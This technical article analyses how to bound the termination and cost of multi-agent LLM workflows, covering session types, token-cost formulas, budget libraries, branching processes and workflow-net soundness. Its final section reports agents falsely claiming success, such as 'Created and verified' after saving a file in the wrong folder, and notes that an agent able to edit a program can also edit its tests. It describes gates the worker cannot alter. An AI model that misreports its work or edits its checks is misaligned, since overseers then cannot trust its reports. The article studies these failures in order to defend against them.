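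Agents A and B fail the test because a and b would each need a higher level than the other. The research pipeline fails for the same reason, since rejecting a draft sends its task back to the queue the task came from.

We can fix the pipeline by giving it a separate queue for each attempt. A new task goes into queue 5. If the reviewer rejects the draft, the task goes into queue 4, and if the reviewer replaces the task with two follow-up tasks, both go into queue 4. Later attempts move down one queue at a time, and after queue 1 the orchestrator accepts the draft or drops the task. Each queue has a lower level than the one before, so every run ends, even though tasks still multiply. The earlier limit of five attempts per task failed because each follow-up task started again from five.

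The run can still be long. One task can lead to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 attempts, so three tasks can lead to 93. Deng and Sangiorgi present four type systems, each more general than the last, and give upper limits on the number of steps for three of them.

### Paying for each message

In *Work Analysis with Resource-Aware Session Types* (2018), Ankush Das, Jan Hoffmann and Frank Pfenning let messages carry units of potential, an allowance for work that exists only in the proof. The sender gives up those units, the receiver gains them, and every operation that counts as work uses some up. Nothing creates potential, so the total work can't exceed the potential the system had at the start plus what came in from outside.

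For example, if a draft and a review cost one unit each, the channel from planner to worker could have this type:

`tasks = { task, carrying 2 units: tasks; stop, carrying 0 units: end }`

A planner that sends n tasks has to supply 2n units. For each task, the worker uses one unit for the draft and one for the review, leaving none. The type checker examines the "accept" and "reject" branches separately, regardless of which one the model will choose. The "accept" branch passes because it needs no more units, but the "reject" branch would need two more for another attempt, so the program fails type checking.

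If each task carries ten units instead, it can pay for five attempts. The program then needs a separate version of the worker for each remaining amount, because in the basic system every process definition has a fixed potential. The effect on `replace` is striking. After one attempt, eight units remain, and the two follow-up tasks have to share them. With four units each, they can make two attempts apiece, so the original task still leads to at most five attempts in total, compared with 31 under the levels. Three tasks lead to at most 15. (Similar types exist for sequential programs.)

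The bound covers only the operations that the analyst chose to count. A loop made up entirely of uncounted operations can run forever without using any potential.

For agents, the closest thing in use is a runtime version. When a Concordat agent hands work to a child agent, Concordat subtracts the child's budget from the parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let a parent increase its own budget. A static type would have to rule out negative amounts before the run, but Sikaroudi lists static types for budgets as future work.

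### MCP and agent-to-agent protocols

Has anyone applied these methods to the protocols that real agents use? For termination and cost, apparently not yet.

The most direct attempt is Schlapbach's *Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols* (2026), which uses the pi-calculus to model the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools. Schlapbach argues that translating Schema-Guided Dialogue, an older research framework, into MCP preserves its behaviour step by step. The proof doesn't quite support this, because the MCP version takes an extra step to validate its input. At best, the two match if internal steps are ignored. None of the paper's listed contributions concerns termination or cost.

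However, one of its proposals would help an analyst. Schlapbach wants tools to declare how a caller should recover from each kind of error, for example by retrying three times or falling back on another tool. The analyst could use a declared number of retries directly in a bound. Fallbacks need more care, because two tools that list each other as fallbacks form a loop.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is for delegating tasks between agents, and the Google-led Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is for shopping. According to *Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026), both have only informal specifications. The paper rewrites UCP's checkout in Langshaw, a formal protocol language, and connects the result to Google's sample agents.

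In Langshaw, each action can happen only once per session, and some actions exclude others, so a checkout session has at most five actions. But the simplest version of the checkout protocol handles a change to the order by cancelling the session and creating a new one. An agent that keeps changing the order can therefore keep opening new sessions, even though each session ends.

Protocol designers may soon add more loops. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 agent protocols in *Beyond Message Passing* and found good support for transport and message formats, but little for clarifying what a message means. They would like agents to ask more clarifying questions. That would probably prevent many mistakes, but the $47,000 incident reportedly began with two agents asking each other for clarification. A clarification mechanism should therefore limit the number of rounds from the start.

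### µACP's resource bounds

*µACP* (Mallick and Chebolu, 2026) makes the most direct claim to combine agent messages with resource bounds. The calculus, first released in January 2026, is for small devices such as sensors. It has four kinds of message (PING, TELL, ASK and OBSERVE) and gives each agent a budget of memory, bandwidth, computing time and energy.

The main theorem on resources states that if every action is feasible, no budget falls below zero in any finite execution. The paper defines an action as feasible if its cost fits within the budget. If "budget" means the original budget, the theorem is false: with a budget of ten units, two messages that cost six each are both feasible, but together they exceed the budget by two. If it means the remaining budget, the theorem is true but only repeats its assumption. The theorem also applies only to finite executions, so it can't be used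 to prove that an execution is finite.

A corollary then limits bandwidth, computing time and energy to a fixed rate multiplied by the elapsed time. Agents A and B could stay within that limit forever by exchanging messages slowly enough.

Another theorem fails for conversations with cycles. It limits a conversation with k states to k messages, on the grounds that a run visits at most k *distinct* states. But A and B can exchange messages forever with only two states, "A's turn" and "B's turn".

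The machine-checked part is sounder but covers less. A model checker found no violations with three to seven agents, and proofs in Coq (now called Rocq) confirm that the counters stay non-negative. In the AAMAS conference version, Mallick and Chebolu say that session types do not account for the resources execution uses, which is true of ordinary session types but not of Das, Hoffmann and Pfenning's.

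µACP does contain what a real bound would need. Every message has a 64-bit header, so every message uses some bandwidth. If the budget were a fixed stock of 64,000 bits that nothing refills, and the transport refused any message that the remaining stock couldn't cover, an agent could send at most 1,000 messages.

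## Converting a limit on attempts into tokens and money

The proofs so far cap the number of steps, messages or attempts, but an operator approves a sum of money. To convert one into the other, an analyst has to cap the price of every call, and the last call of a run can cost many times as much as the first.

### Histories that grow

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so an agent usually resends the whole conversation each time. Suppose the first call reads c tokens of instructions, and each call then adds g tokens to the history through the model's reply and the tool's result. The calls read c, c + g, c + 2g and so on, so n calls read

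n·c + g·n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. With c = 2,000 and g = 1,500, ten calls read 87,500 tokens and 20 calls read 325,000. Twice as many calls therefore read 3.7 times as much. Two separate conversations of ten calls each would read only 175,000 tokens, so a bound of 20 calls doesn't fix the price until the analyst knows where the histories restart.

This growth accounts for most of the cost in practice. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as multi-round chats about code, mainly because of their input. The paper describes the growth of that input as exponential, but if the history grows by a fixed amount per call, the total grows quadratically with the number of calls.

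The formula gives a bound only if c and g are upper limits, but a tool can return a result of any size. *Token Budgets*, a June 2026 paper by the independent researcher Sajjad Khan, describes a program that put an image into a prompt as text and produced an input of 254,201 tokens. In another case, a model that kept notes on an agent's work read up to two million tokens in one call. The orchestrator therefore has to cut off tool results at a fixed length. Otherwise, the analyst has to assume that every call fills the model's context window, the most text it can read at once. With a window of 200,000 tokens, 20 calls could read four million tokens.

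Khan also ran the same retry task with different models under AutoGen's limit of four turns. The task cost $0.0017 with GPT-4o mini and $0.049 with Claude Haiku 4.5, 28 times as much. The limit on turns doesn't control the price per token or how much a model writes, and the models differ in both.

### From tokens to a price

Providers charge separately for input and output. Khan's tests used GPT-4o's rates of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those rates, with at most 1,000 output tokens per call, the ten calls above cost at most $0.32 and the 20 calls at most $1.01.

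We can calculate the maximum cost of a whole workflow in the same way. The four-step example with repairs allowed 39 attempts. If every attempt is an agent with a fresh history and up to 25 turns, it reads at most 500,000 tokens and writes at most 25,000, so it costs at most $1.50. The whole run then costs at most $58.50, provided that ordinary code does the checking.

That figure can be too low for several reasons. Reasoning models, for example, write tokens that the user pays for but never sees. According to Khan, these can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible output, and the usual cap on output doesn't cover them. The bound therefore needs a separate cap on reasoning tokens, which some providers offer as a setting.

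Caching lowers the price, but a bound can't include the discount. In the 20-call conversation, only 30,500 of the 325,000 input tokens are new, and the rest repeat earlier text. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for repeated text, as Anthropic does, the input costs the same as 59,950 ordinary tokens. But caches expire, for example while a workflow waits overnight for someone's approval. If a provider charges extra to store text in the cache, the worst case has to include that charge.

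Prices can also change during a long run, and so can the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. A bound in tokens still holds after a price change but not after a tokenizer change. Either change invalidates a bound in dollars.

Then there are the calls already in flight when the money runs out. Suppose an orchestrator adds up costs only as calls return, and starts new calls as long as the total is below a cap B. If k calls can run at once and each costs up to m, spending can reach almost B + k·m. With a cap of $10, 20 parallel calls and $0.50 per call, that is almost $20. Reserving the maximum price before each call closes the gap. (Cancelling the calls is less reliable, partly because the final usage report may never arrive.)

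### Sixty-three overruns

Khan's catalogue shows that such overruns keep happening, though not how often. Khan selected 21 open-source agent projects with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub and searched their issue trackers for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Of 167 candidate reports, 110 qualified because they described a loss, a specific failure mechanism or a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem. Khan counts 63 of these as confirmed overruns, 28 as gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 as feature requests and five as borderline. The largest loss was about $2,150, and one user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days.

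A second person, Zahid Hussain, labelled the reports independently. The two agreed in 89% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Their labels were fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' comments and feature requests. Khan's split into 63, 28, 14 and 5 is a separate grouping that can't be reconstructed from those labels alone, so their agreement doesn't validate the number 63.

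Retry loops were the most common mechanism, accounting for 27 of the 110 reports. Another 22 involved costs that users couldn't see properly, and 13 involved growing context. These counts are rough because the raters agreed only moderately on the mechanisms (kappa = 0.44).

The bigger problem is that Khan picked the projects partly because they had budget options or reports of overruns. As a check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost and found qualifying reports in 12 of them, though only one person did the labelling. The failure is not confined to a few badly written frameworks, but the share of workflows it affects is unknown.

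### A budget that a program can't copy

In most programming languages, two parts of a program can hold the same budget and both spend it. Khan's Rust library prevents this by making the budget an affine value, which a program can use at most once. Spending consumes the budget and returns a new one with the remainder. Splitting consumes it and returns two budgets that add up to the original. The Rust compiler rejects any program that copies a budget, spends the same one twice, or spends one it has already split. A program may still discard a budget, since that can only reduce spending.

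The compiler doesn't know any prices, so the dollar cap comes from ordinary arithmetic during the run. Before each call, the library reserves an upper estimate of the cost and refuses the call if the reservation exceeds what remains. Afterwards it refunds the difference between the reservation and the cost that the provider reports. If the provider bills c_i for call i, r_i is the amount the library keeps for it, and B₀ is the cap, the theorem states that

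Σ c_i ≤ Σ r_i ≤ B₀.

The right-hand inequality follows from the subtraction. The left-hand one depends on people and companies outside the program:

| What has to hold | What supplies it |
|---|---|
| Nobody copies a budget, spends it twice or spends it after handing it on | The Rust compiler, for the source code |
| Reservations never exceed the cap | One subtraction before each call |
| The reservation covers the input | An estimate that Khan calibrated by experiment |
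| The model writes no more than the requested maximum | The provider |
| Reported usage is no lower than billed usage | The provider, if the library gives refunds |
| The price stays the same | The provider, and an operator who keeps the price list current |

Even the first row stops at the source code. Khan has not proved that the compiled program preserves the property.

### Three agents and one budget

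To test what the compiler adds in practice, Khan ran three agents at the same time on a shared budget. Each call costs 23 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent, so the three calls together cost 69 units.

| Program | Cap | Agents that ran | Spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, split budget | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
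| Rust, split budget | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

In the first program, all three agents check the budget before any of them has recorded its spending. Each check passes, and together the agents overspend. A lock fixes this by letting only one agent at a time check the budget and reserve from it. Khan also tried a lock in Rust, with a shorter prompt, and that worked too.

The zero in the third row is less impressive than it looks because the program did nothing. Each agent received 20 units but needed to reserve 31, so the library refused every call. The 30 runs also used settings that make the model's answers nearly identical, so they demonstrate a mechanism but don't measure a failure rate. The useful result is that three Rust versions of the faulty program failed to compile. Rust programmers who use the library can't make this particular mistake, which Python programmers have to avoid by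 remembering the lock.

For a single agent, the compiler does not improve the odds of staying under the cap. Khan found that a four-line Python counter with the same estimates also stayed under it in all 30 runs. Five existing setups exceeded a cap of $0.02 every time. Three of them, built on LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limited steps instead of money. The other two added up the cost after each call, too late to refuse the call. In another 160 runs with more variable model settings, the Rust library never exceeded its cap.

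### The price of caution

The library's default estimate reserves four to six times what calls cost. It counts every byte of the prompt as a token, although a token usually covers several bytes. For Anthropic's models it also doubles the result, because the undoubled count was too low by a factor of 1.88 in the worst test case. Doubling leaves little room for an unusual prompt, and because the factor comes from measurement, it doesn't prove that the estimate is always high enough.

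Refunds return the unused part of a reservation, but a large reservation can still block a call that would have fit within the budget. In a trial with the Rust agent framework Rig and a cap of $0.05, the library allowed 22 tasks, refused 18 and left almost a cent unspent. Adapting the estimate to past calls lowers the median reservation to 2.1 times the real cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens brings the reservation close to the real cost, but adds roughly one to two seconds per call.

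The guarantee holds only if the output cap covers everything the provider bills, so it fails for reasoning models. For these models, Khan recommends using the provider's reasoning limits as the main control and the library only as a backup.

It also fails if the provider under-reports usage. In a simulation where the provider reported half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap, by 14% on average across all sessions. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 did, by 138% on average. With the same under-reporting, correcting the balance against the real bill after every three calls reduced the overruns to 593 sessions and an average of 23%. An operator who can't rely on the reports could also count each reservation as spent, with no refunds. The cap would then hold whatever the provider reports, but the usable budget would be much smaller.

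Any conversion to money can also get the units wrong. *Token Budgets* defines its unit as a hundred-thousandth of a dollar, but its sample code labels 10,000 units as $0.01 instead of $0.10. Its reservation for reasoning tokens has the same tenfold error. The compiler accepts both values because they are plain whole numbers.

### Dividing a budget among agents

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) addresses delegation without relying on a particular programming language. Its contract is a record that lists an agent's inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, time limit, success criteria and stopping conditions. When agents delegate, a conservation rule limits the agents' total consumption to the parent's budget.

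The orchestrator first sets aside 10% to 15% of the budget as a reserve. It then divides the rest equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each task, or according to what the agents request. With a budget of 100,000 tokens, a reserve of 10,000 and three agents with weights of 3, 2 and 1, the agents receive 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000 tokens. If the first agent finishes after using 25,000, its unused 20,000 tokens raise the reserve to 30,000.

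The printed formula for this pool adds the reserve and the unused amounts but doesn't subtract what the pool has already given to other agents. An orchestrator that recalculated the pool this way after each grant could hand out the same 20,000 tokens twice, so a safe implementation has to keep one running balance.

The rule also works only if every agent stays within its share. Ye and Tan acknowledge that they can't guarantee this, because exactly how much a call uses is known only when it returns, so a single large call can exceed the limit. If no call uses more than m tokens and each agent makes one call at a time, an agent can overshoot its share by almost m. Three agents whose calls use up to 10,000 tokens each should therefore share only 70,000 of the 100,000 tokens.

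They report no violations of the conservation rule in 50 trials of a three-agent research pipeline, but in one of those trials an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it. Both can be true because the software enforces the rule when it hands out the shares, while the overshoot happens when an agent spends its share.

They also tested a coder and a reviewer on 70 programming problems with Gemini 2.5 models. With a contract, the agents used 90% fewer tokens, 3,461 on average instead of 34,606. They solved 52.9% of the problems instead of 60.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But agents with a contract also had a maximum of three rounds instead of six and were told how much budget remained. Their average run used less than a tenth of the 50,000-token limit, so the limit probably accounted for little of the saving. In two smaller experiments,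 on logic puzzles and crisis messages, tighter contracts saved tokens, but the tightest ones reduced accuracy somewhat.

The two approaches are more similar than they appear. Khan compared them on the same task with a cap that allowed some calls and not others, and neither exceeded the cap.

### Writing the cost into a type

A type system can compute a cost bound before the program runs. Mannucci and Thuro (2025), in *Resource-Bounded Type Theory*, write

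Γ ⊢_{r; b} t : A

to mean that program t has type A and costs at most b, within a budget of r. (Γ lists the types of the variables.) Costs of consecutive operations add up. For a choice between branches, the rule takes the more expensive branch, so the bound covers whichever answer a model gives.

Suppose a review costs at most 3 cents and a revision at most 8, and the orchestrator's own steps are free. The bound for one round of review follows line by line:

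```
d : Draft                                      0
review(d) : Bool                               3 + 0 = 3
revise(d) : Draft                              8 + 0 = 8
if review(d) then d else revise(d) : Draft     3 + max(0, 8) = 11
```

Reusing a variable such as d costs nothing, and a function call costs as much as the function plus its argument. The last line costs as much as the condition plus the more expensive branch. The program therefore fits a budget of 12 cents. The system has no loops, so a limit of five rounds means writing out five nested copies of the round.

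The published theorem that the real cost never exceeds the computed bound is false for programs that pass functions to other functions. For example, a function might receive an agent and call it twice on the same draft. Inside the function, the agent is a variable, which is counted as costing nothing, so the function appears to be free. When the function is applied to `revise`, the computed bound is 0 + 8 = 8 cents, but running it costs 16. This problem can arise in practice because orchestrators often take agents as parameters. Derivations that only pass data, like the one above, avoid it.

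The sequel, *Resource-Bounded Martin-Löf Type Theory* (Mannucci and Thuro, 2026), fixes this by recording the cost of a call in the function's type, so two calls to an 8-cent agent count as 16 cents. It also adds a rule for loops that run n times, where each round's cost can depend on its number. If round i costs c + g·i, starting from round 0, the rule gives n·c + g·n(n − 1)/2 plus the loop's overhead, which is the formula for growing histories.

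The 2025 paper works through binary search, and its machine-checked proof is unfinished. The sequel adds examples such as merge sort and matrix multiplication. Nobody has yet applied either system to an agent workflow, where the costs that the derivation assumes would again come from estimates and providers.

### What a run costs on average

Most runs cost far less than the worst case, so an operator planning a monthly budget also wants to know the average. If a reviewer rejects each draft independently with probability r, the average number of attempts without a cap is 1/(1 − r). With a cap of M attempts, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives an average of (1 − r^M)/(1 − r). For a cap of five, the average is 1.9 attempts if the reviewer rejects half the drafts, but on hard tasks it comes close to the worst case, reaching 4.1 if the reviewer rejects nine in ten.

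The same paper shows why checking late adds work. Suppose each step of a task goes wrong with probability 1%, a check catches every error, and a failed check means starting that segment again. With a single check after 100 steps, the task takes an average of 2.7 attempts and 276 steps, counting each check as one step. Checking after every ten steps reduces the average to 122 steps.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses average costs to choose a model. If a call costs c and succeeds with probability p, one success costs c/p on average. A model that charges $0.002 per call and succeeds 90% of the time therefore costs less per success than one that charges $0.010 and succeeds 99% of the time. The paper's system also takes votes on every step, so the full cost formula for single-step subtasks divides by 2p − 1 instead of p. This makes c/p unreliable for comparing models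 when one is right only slightly more than half the time.

*The 4/δ Bound* (2025) treats a loop with several stages, run between a model and a verifier, as an absorbing Markov chain. This is a set of stages with fixed probabilities of moving between them and a final stage that the process never leaves. If the matrix Q holds the probabilities of moving between unfinished stages, the row sums of (I − Q)⁻¹ give the average number of steps from each stage to the end. For the loop in the paper, this average is (4 − 3δ)/δ, where δ is the probability of making progress, so δ = 0.2 gives an average of 17 steps. The 4/δ in the title is an upper bound on the average, and a single run can take longer.

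When the history grows, you can't calculate the average cost from the average number of calls alone. Suppose a reviewer accepts one draft in ten, so the average run has ten calls. A run of exactly ten calls reads 87,500 tokens, but the average over all runs is 155,000, because the few very long runs exceed 87,500 by much more than the short runs fall below it.

### When tasks multiply

The research pipeline needs a different calculation because its reviewer can replace a task with two follow-up tasks. The reviewer accepts a draft with probability a, rejects it with probability r and replaces the task with probability s, where a + r + s = 1. This calculation assumes for now that these probabilities are fixed and that review outcomes are independent.

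Let E be the average number of drafts that one task causes, including those for its follow-up tasks. The first draft always happens. A rejection leaves one task still to do and a replacement leaves two, so

E = 1 + r·E + 2s·E.

If the average is finite, E = 1/(1 − r − 2s), which simplifies to 1/(a − s). With a = 0.6, r = 0.25 and s = 0.15, a task needs an average of 1/0.45, or about 2.2 drafts. The pipeline's three tasks need an average of about 6.7 drafts in total.

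Now suppose the probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Each draft leaves 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.1 tasks on average, so the queue tends to grow. The run may still end early by luck. Let q be the probability that the work from one task eventually ends. It ends at once if the reviewer accepts. After a rejection, one task has to end, and after a replacement, two have to end independently, so

q = a + r·q + s·q².

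The solutions are q = 1 and q = a/s, which is 0.75 here. Starting with zero and repeatedly putting the result back into the right-hand side gives the probability that the work ends within one generation of tasks, then two, then three: 0.30, 0.43, 0.50 and so on. These values rise towards 0.75 and can't pass it, so 0.75 is the solution that applies. Each task therefore has a 25% chance of never ending. The probability that all three end is 0.75³, or 42%, so the run has a 58% chance of never ending.

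Mathematicians call this a branching process. The work ends with probability 1 if the reviewer accepts at least as often as it replaces. Rejections make the run longer but don't affect whether it ends, unless the reviewer rejects every draft. When accepting and replacing are equally likely (a = s), the work still ends with probability 1, but the average number of drafts is infinite. Proving that a run ends with probability 1 therefore doesn't show that its average cost is finite.

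*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) applies the same mathematics to agents that create other agents, though it is about harm rather than money. If each agent passes its authority to R new agents on average, and R is below 1, the expected number of agents with authority is 1/(1 − R). For the first pipeline, where a draft leaves 0.55 tasks on average, this again gives 2.2.

### Why the probabilities are doubtful

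These formulas assume independent reviews, although a reviewer is likely to keep rejecting drafts of a hard task.

The effect on the pipeline can be large. Suppose three-quarters of tasks are easy, with probabilities of 0.7 for acceptance, 0.25 for rejection and 0.05 for replacement, and the rest are hard, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.45. Averaged over first drafts, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, as in the safe example. But if the follow-up tasks of a hard task are also hard, its work has only a two-thirds chance (0.3/0.45) of ending. Each initial task then has a 1 in 12 chance of never ending, and a run with three tasks has a 23% chance of going on forever, whereas a calculation from the averages gives a chance of zero.

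Tasks can also fail together. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* gives the example of a defect that all agents share, which invalidates any calculation that treats their failures as independent. In the pipeline, a broken search tool would spoil every draft at once.

The number of tokens a coding agent uses varies between runs of the same task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that the problems that used the most tokens also varied the most from run to run. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured a typical spread of a factor of 1.34 between identical runs, and cites earlier work in which two runs of the same prompt differed by a factor of 30. None of the task descriptions it tested reduced the spread, so clearer instructions are unlikely to make the bill predictable.

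### What a probabilistic proof needs

A proof about averages doesn't need independence. The standard method is the ranking supermartingale, which Aleksandar Chakarov and Sriram Sankaranarayanan introduced in 2013. Like a ranking function, it is a measure of the state that is never negative, but it only has to fall by at least some fixed amount ε per step *on average*, whatever has happened before. If it starts at V, the run ends with probability 1 and takes at most V/ε steps on average.

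For the pipeline, the measure can be the number of unfinished tasks. Each draft lowers it by 1 with probability a and raises it by 1 with probability s, so on average it falls by a − s. With three tasks and a − s = 0.45, the method gives an average of at most 3/0.45 ≈ 6.7 drafts, the same as before.

This condition is hard to establish because it must hold "whatever has happened before". The reviewer has to accept more often than it replaces, by a fixed margin, after every possible history, including one that contains nine rejections of an impossible task or a document written by an attacker. Test results can't establish this, because they give averages over the tasks tested. Software can guarantee such odds only for random choices it makes itself, not for a model's outputs.

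With a fixed budget of ten credits, as in the earlier termination proof, the probabilities determine only how often the credits run out before the work is done. If the outcome of each draft is independent, about 14% of runs stop with tasks left in the queue when the probabilities are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, and about 83% do when they are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

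## Checking that a run that stops has finished its work

A budget of ten credits forces the research pipeline to stop, but it may stop with 13 tasks still in the queue. To rule that out, an analyst has to prove that every run stops and that the queue is empty when it does. Analysts usually do this by proving soundness, a property Wil van der Aalst introduced for business processes in the 1990s.

### Three conditions

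A workflow net is a Petri net with a `start` place that no arrow enters and an `end` place that no arrow leaves. Every place and transition lies on some path from `start` to `end`, and a run begins with a single mark in `start`. Prinz, Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Deciding Reachability and the Covering Problem with Diagnostics*, state the three conditions for soundness exactly:

1. Whatever has happened so far, the run can still reach the marking with one mark in `end` and none anywhere else.
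2. Whenever `end` holds a mark, it holds exactly one and every other place is empty.
3. Every transition can fire in at least one run.

Soundness alone allows endless runs, but together with a termination proof it guarantees that every run finishes properly. When a run ends, no transition can fire from its last marking. Soundness guarantees that the run can still reach the final marking from there, so it must already be at the final marking.

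Real process models often fail this test. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (Blondin, Finkel and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found flaws such as deadlocks in more than 20% of the models in SAP's reference collection.

### Joining the end to the start

Van der Aalst found a way to reduce soundness to two older properties. Add one transition that takes a mark from `end` and puts it back in `start`. The original net is sound exactly when this joined net is live and bounded. (Live here means that every transition can always fire again later, which differs from the liveness of session types.)

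If a run can finish with a task left over, the next lap starts with one task too many. Extra marks never block a transition, so each lap can add another, and the joined net is unbounded. If a run can get stuck before `end`, the joining transition can't fire again, so the net isn't live. A useless transition also makes it not live. Conversely, if the joined net is live, every run can still get a mark to `end`. If the net is also bounded, no other marks can remain when that happens.

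The joined net runs forever by design, so it is no use for proving termination.

Checking liveness on its own is as hard as reachability, which has Ackermann-sized running times. *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* (Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt, 2022) avoids this by asking whether the joined net can always return to its starting marking. It proves that soundness is EXPSPACE-complete, the same class as boundedness. Checking both that a net is sound and that no place ever holds two marks is PSPACE-complete, according to *Polynomial Analysis Algorithms for Free Choice Probabilistic Workflow Nets* (2016).

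The check takes much less computation for free-choice nets. In such a net, two transitions that share an input place must have the same input places, so whenever one can fire, so can the other. The reviewer's three verdicts fit this rule because each takes one mark from `draft` and needs nothing else. Prinz and colleagues report that checking soundness takes cubic time for these nets, with diagnostics that help locate the error. They also report that industrial process models are mostly free-choice.

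| Kind of workflow net | Deciding soundness |
|---|---|
| Free-choice | Cubic time |
| Any, with at most one mark per place also required | PSPACE-complete |
| Any | EXPSPACE-complete |
| With reset arcs | Undecidable |

The fast method doesn't cover the pipeline. A sound free-choice net whose arrows each carry one mark never has two marks in the same place, so it can't represent a queue of three interchangeable tasks. A shared budget also violates the free-choice rule if one step needs a task and a credit while another needs only the task. The fast method suits workflows with fixed steps, branches and parallel paths.

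### Cancelling someone else's work

A net that is sound for one request may fail when two users' requests move through it at the same time. Blondin and colleagues give an example with a transition that completes one request and resets the places where work is waiting. A single request can always finish properly, but when there are two, the transition can finish the first and delete the second one's marks, so only one mark ever reaches `end`.

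Free-choice nets without resets don't have this problem. *Verifying generalised and structural soundness of workflow nets via relaxations* (2022) notes that such a net is sound for every number of requests if it is sound for one.

With reset arcs, every version of soundness that researchers have studied is undecidable. The 2024 paper proved this for the last open case, soundness for every number of requests. It also gives a procedure that always returns a correct answer, either that one request can always complete or that some number of requests cannot always complete. When both are true, it may return either. Its worst-case running time is impractical, though the paper leaves open whether real workflows would be easier.

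Bhardwaj and colleagues prove only that their graphs stop, not that they are sound. They cite this undecidability as the reason, since a repair restores a spent budget. Their choice is reasonable, but the undecidability applies to the class of nets as a whole. If every counter in a particular workflow has a cap, its net has finitely many markings, so a program can list them and check all three conditions.

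### Letting the pipeline give up

The pipeline with ten credits fails the first condition, because no step can remove the tasks left over when the credits run out.

The simplest repair is a transition named `abandon`, which removes a task from the queue and records it as unfinished. The weights from the 21-step proof no longer work, because abandoning a task must lower the sum and they gave a task a weight of 0. One set that works is 4 for `request`, 1 for `task`, 3 for `draft`, 3 for `credit` and 0 for `done`.

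| Transition | Removes | Adds | Change in the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| plan | 1 request | 3 tasks | −4 + 3 = −1 |
| work | 1 task, 1 credit | 1 draft | −4 + 3 = −1 |
| accept | 1 draft | 1 done | −3 + 0 = −3 |
| reject | 1 draft | 1 task | −3 + 1 = −2 |
| replace | 1 draft | 2 tasks | −3 + 2 = −1 |
| abandon | 1 task | nothing | −1 |

The sum starts at 4 + 10 × 3 = 34, so no run has more than 34 steps, and a run can reach that limit. The planner runs once, the worker and reviewer alternate ten times with a replacement each time, and the orchestrator then abandons the 13 remaining tasks, which makes 1 + 20 + 13 = 34 steps. The old weights still show that at most 21 of the steps are model calls, because abandoning a task needs no model and leaves the old sum unchanged.

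Every run also empties the queue. A run ends only when no transition can fire. A waiting request would allow planning, a waiting draft would allow a verdict, and a waiting task would allow `abandon`, so none of these can remain when the run ends.

However, the net also permits a run that plans three tasks and then immediately abandons them all, with ten credits unspent. An operator would want the orchestrator to abandon tasks only when the credits are gone. This rule needs an inhibitor arc because it tests whether the place that holds the credits is empty.

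The bound of 34 still holds under the new rule, because the rule only removes runs. The claim about the queue must be checked again, since removing a step can create a new dead end. It doesn't here, because a waiting task can go to the worker if a credit remains, and the orchestrator can abandon the task if none does.

An ordinary net can imitate this test because there are never more than ten credits. It needs an extra place, `spent`, that gains a mark whenever the worker uses a credit. The marks in `credit` and `spent` then always total ten, so `abandon` can check that no credits remain by requiring ten marks in `spent` and putting them straight back. The general undecidability results for zero tests depend on unbounded counters.

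### Clearing up the leftovers

Strict soundness requires more than an empty queue. If the reviewer accepts the first three drafts, the run ends with three marks in `done` and seven in `credit`, but the second condition allows only one mark in `end`. The net therefore needs steps that drain the unused credits and collect the finished drafts, and then a final step that waits until every other place is empty. That wait requires more zero tests, which the `spent` trick can provide because every place in this net has a cap. A final step with reset arcs would be shorter to write, but it would put the net in the class for which no general algorithm exists.

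Credits left unused when a run ends are mostly a bookkeeping matter, as long as the next run starts with a fresh budget, but unused approvals can matter a great deal. Suppose a person approves a deployment, the run ends without deploying, and the approval stays in a database that the next run reads. The next run can then use that approval to deploy something nobody has approved.

### Who decides that the work is done

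A workflow can satisfy all of these conditions without doing any useful work. The lazy run empties the queue, and so does a run in which the reviewer accepts three blank pages. In the net, a mark in `done` shows only that the `accept` transition fired.

If that transition fires because a model reported success, the report does not prove that the work is finished. The termination proof holds whatever text the model outputs, including "all tests pass" when it ran no tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe an agent that reported "Created and verified" after saving a file in the wrong folder. They also quote the documentation of an agent system that DeepSeek released in August 2026, which describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later.

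Their alternative is a gate, a check that the worker cannot alter. A gate must be separate from the worker, must not read the worker's account of what happened, and must keep its code in files the worker can't edit. A validation script in the same repository as the work often fails the last requirement, because an agent that can edit the program can also edit the test.

A gate has three possible verdicts: pass, reject, or unable to judge. If it can't parse a file that the worker wrote, it should reject the file so that the worker can try again. If it can't parse its own reference data, it should return "unable to judge" and the run should stop, because another attempt can't help. The workflow's author declares in advance which files belong to the worker and which to the gate, so choosing the verdict requires no guessing.

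The completion theorem states that if a run ends in DONE, its log contains a passing gate verdict for every step. The proof follows the code. The loop can return DONE on only one line, that line requires a passing verdict, and the previous line has already written the verdict to the log. No condition anywhere reads the worker's own claim. (The paper names this "soundness of DONE", which is unrelated to van der Aalst's soundness.)

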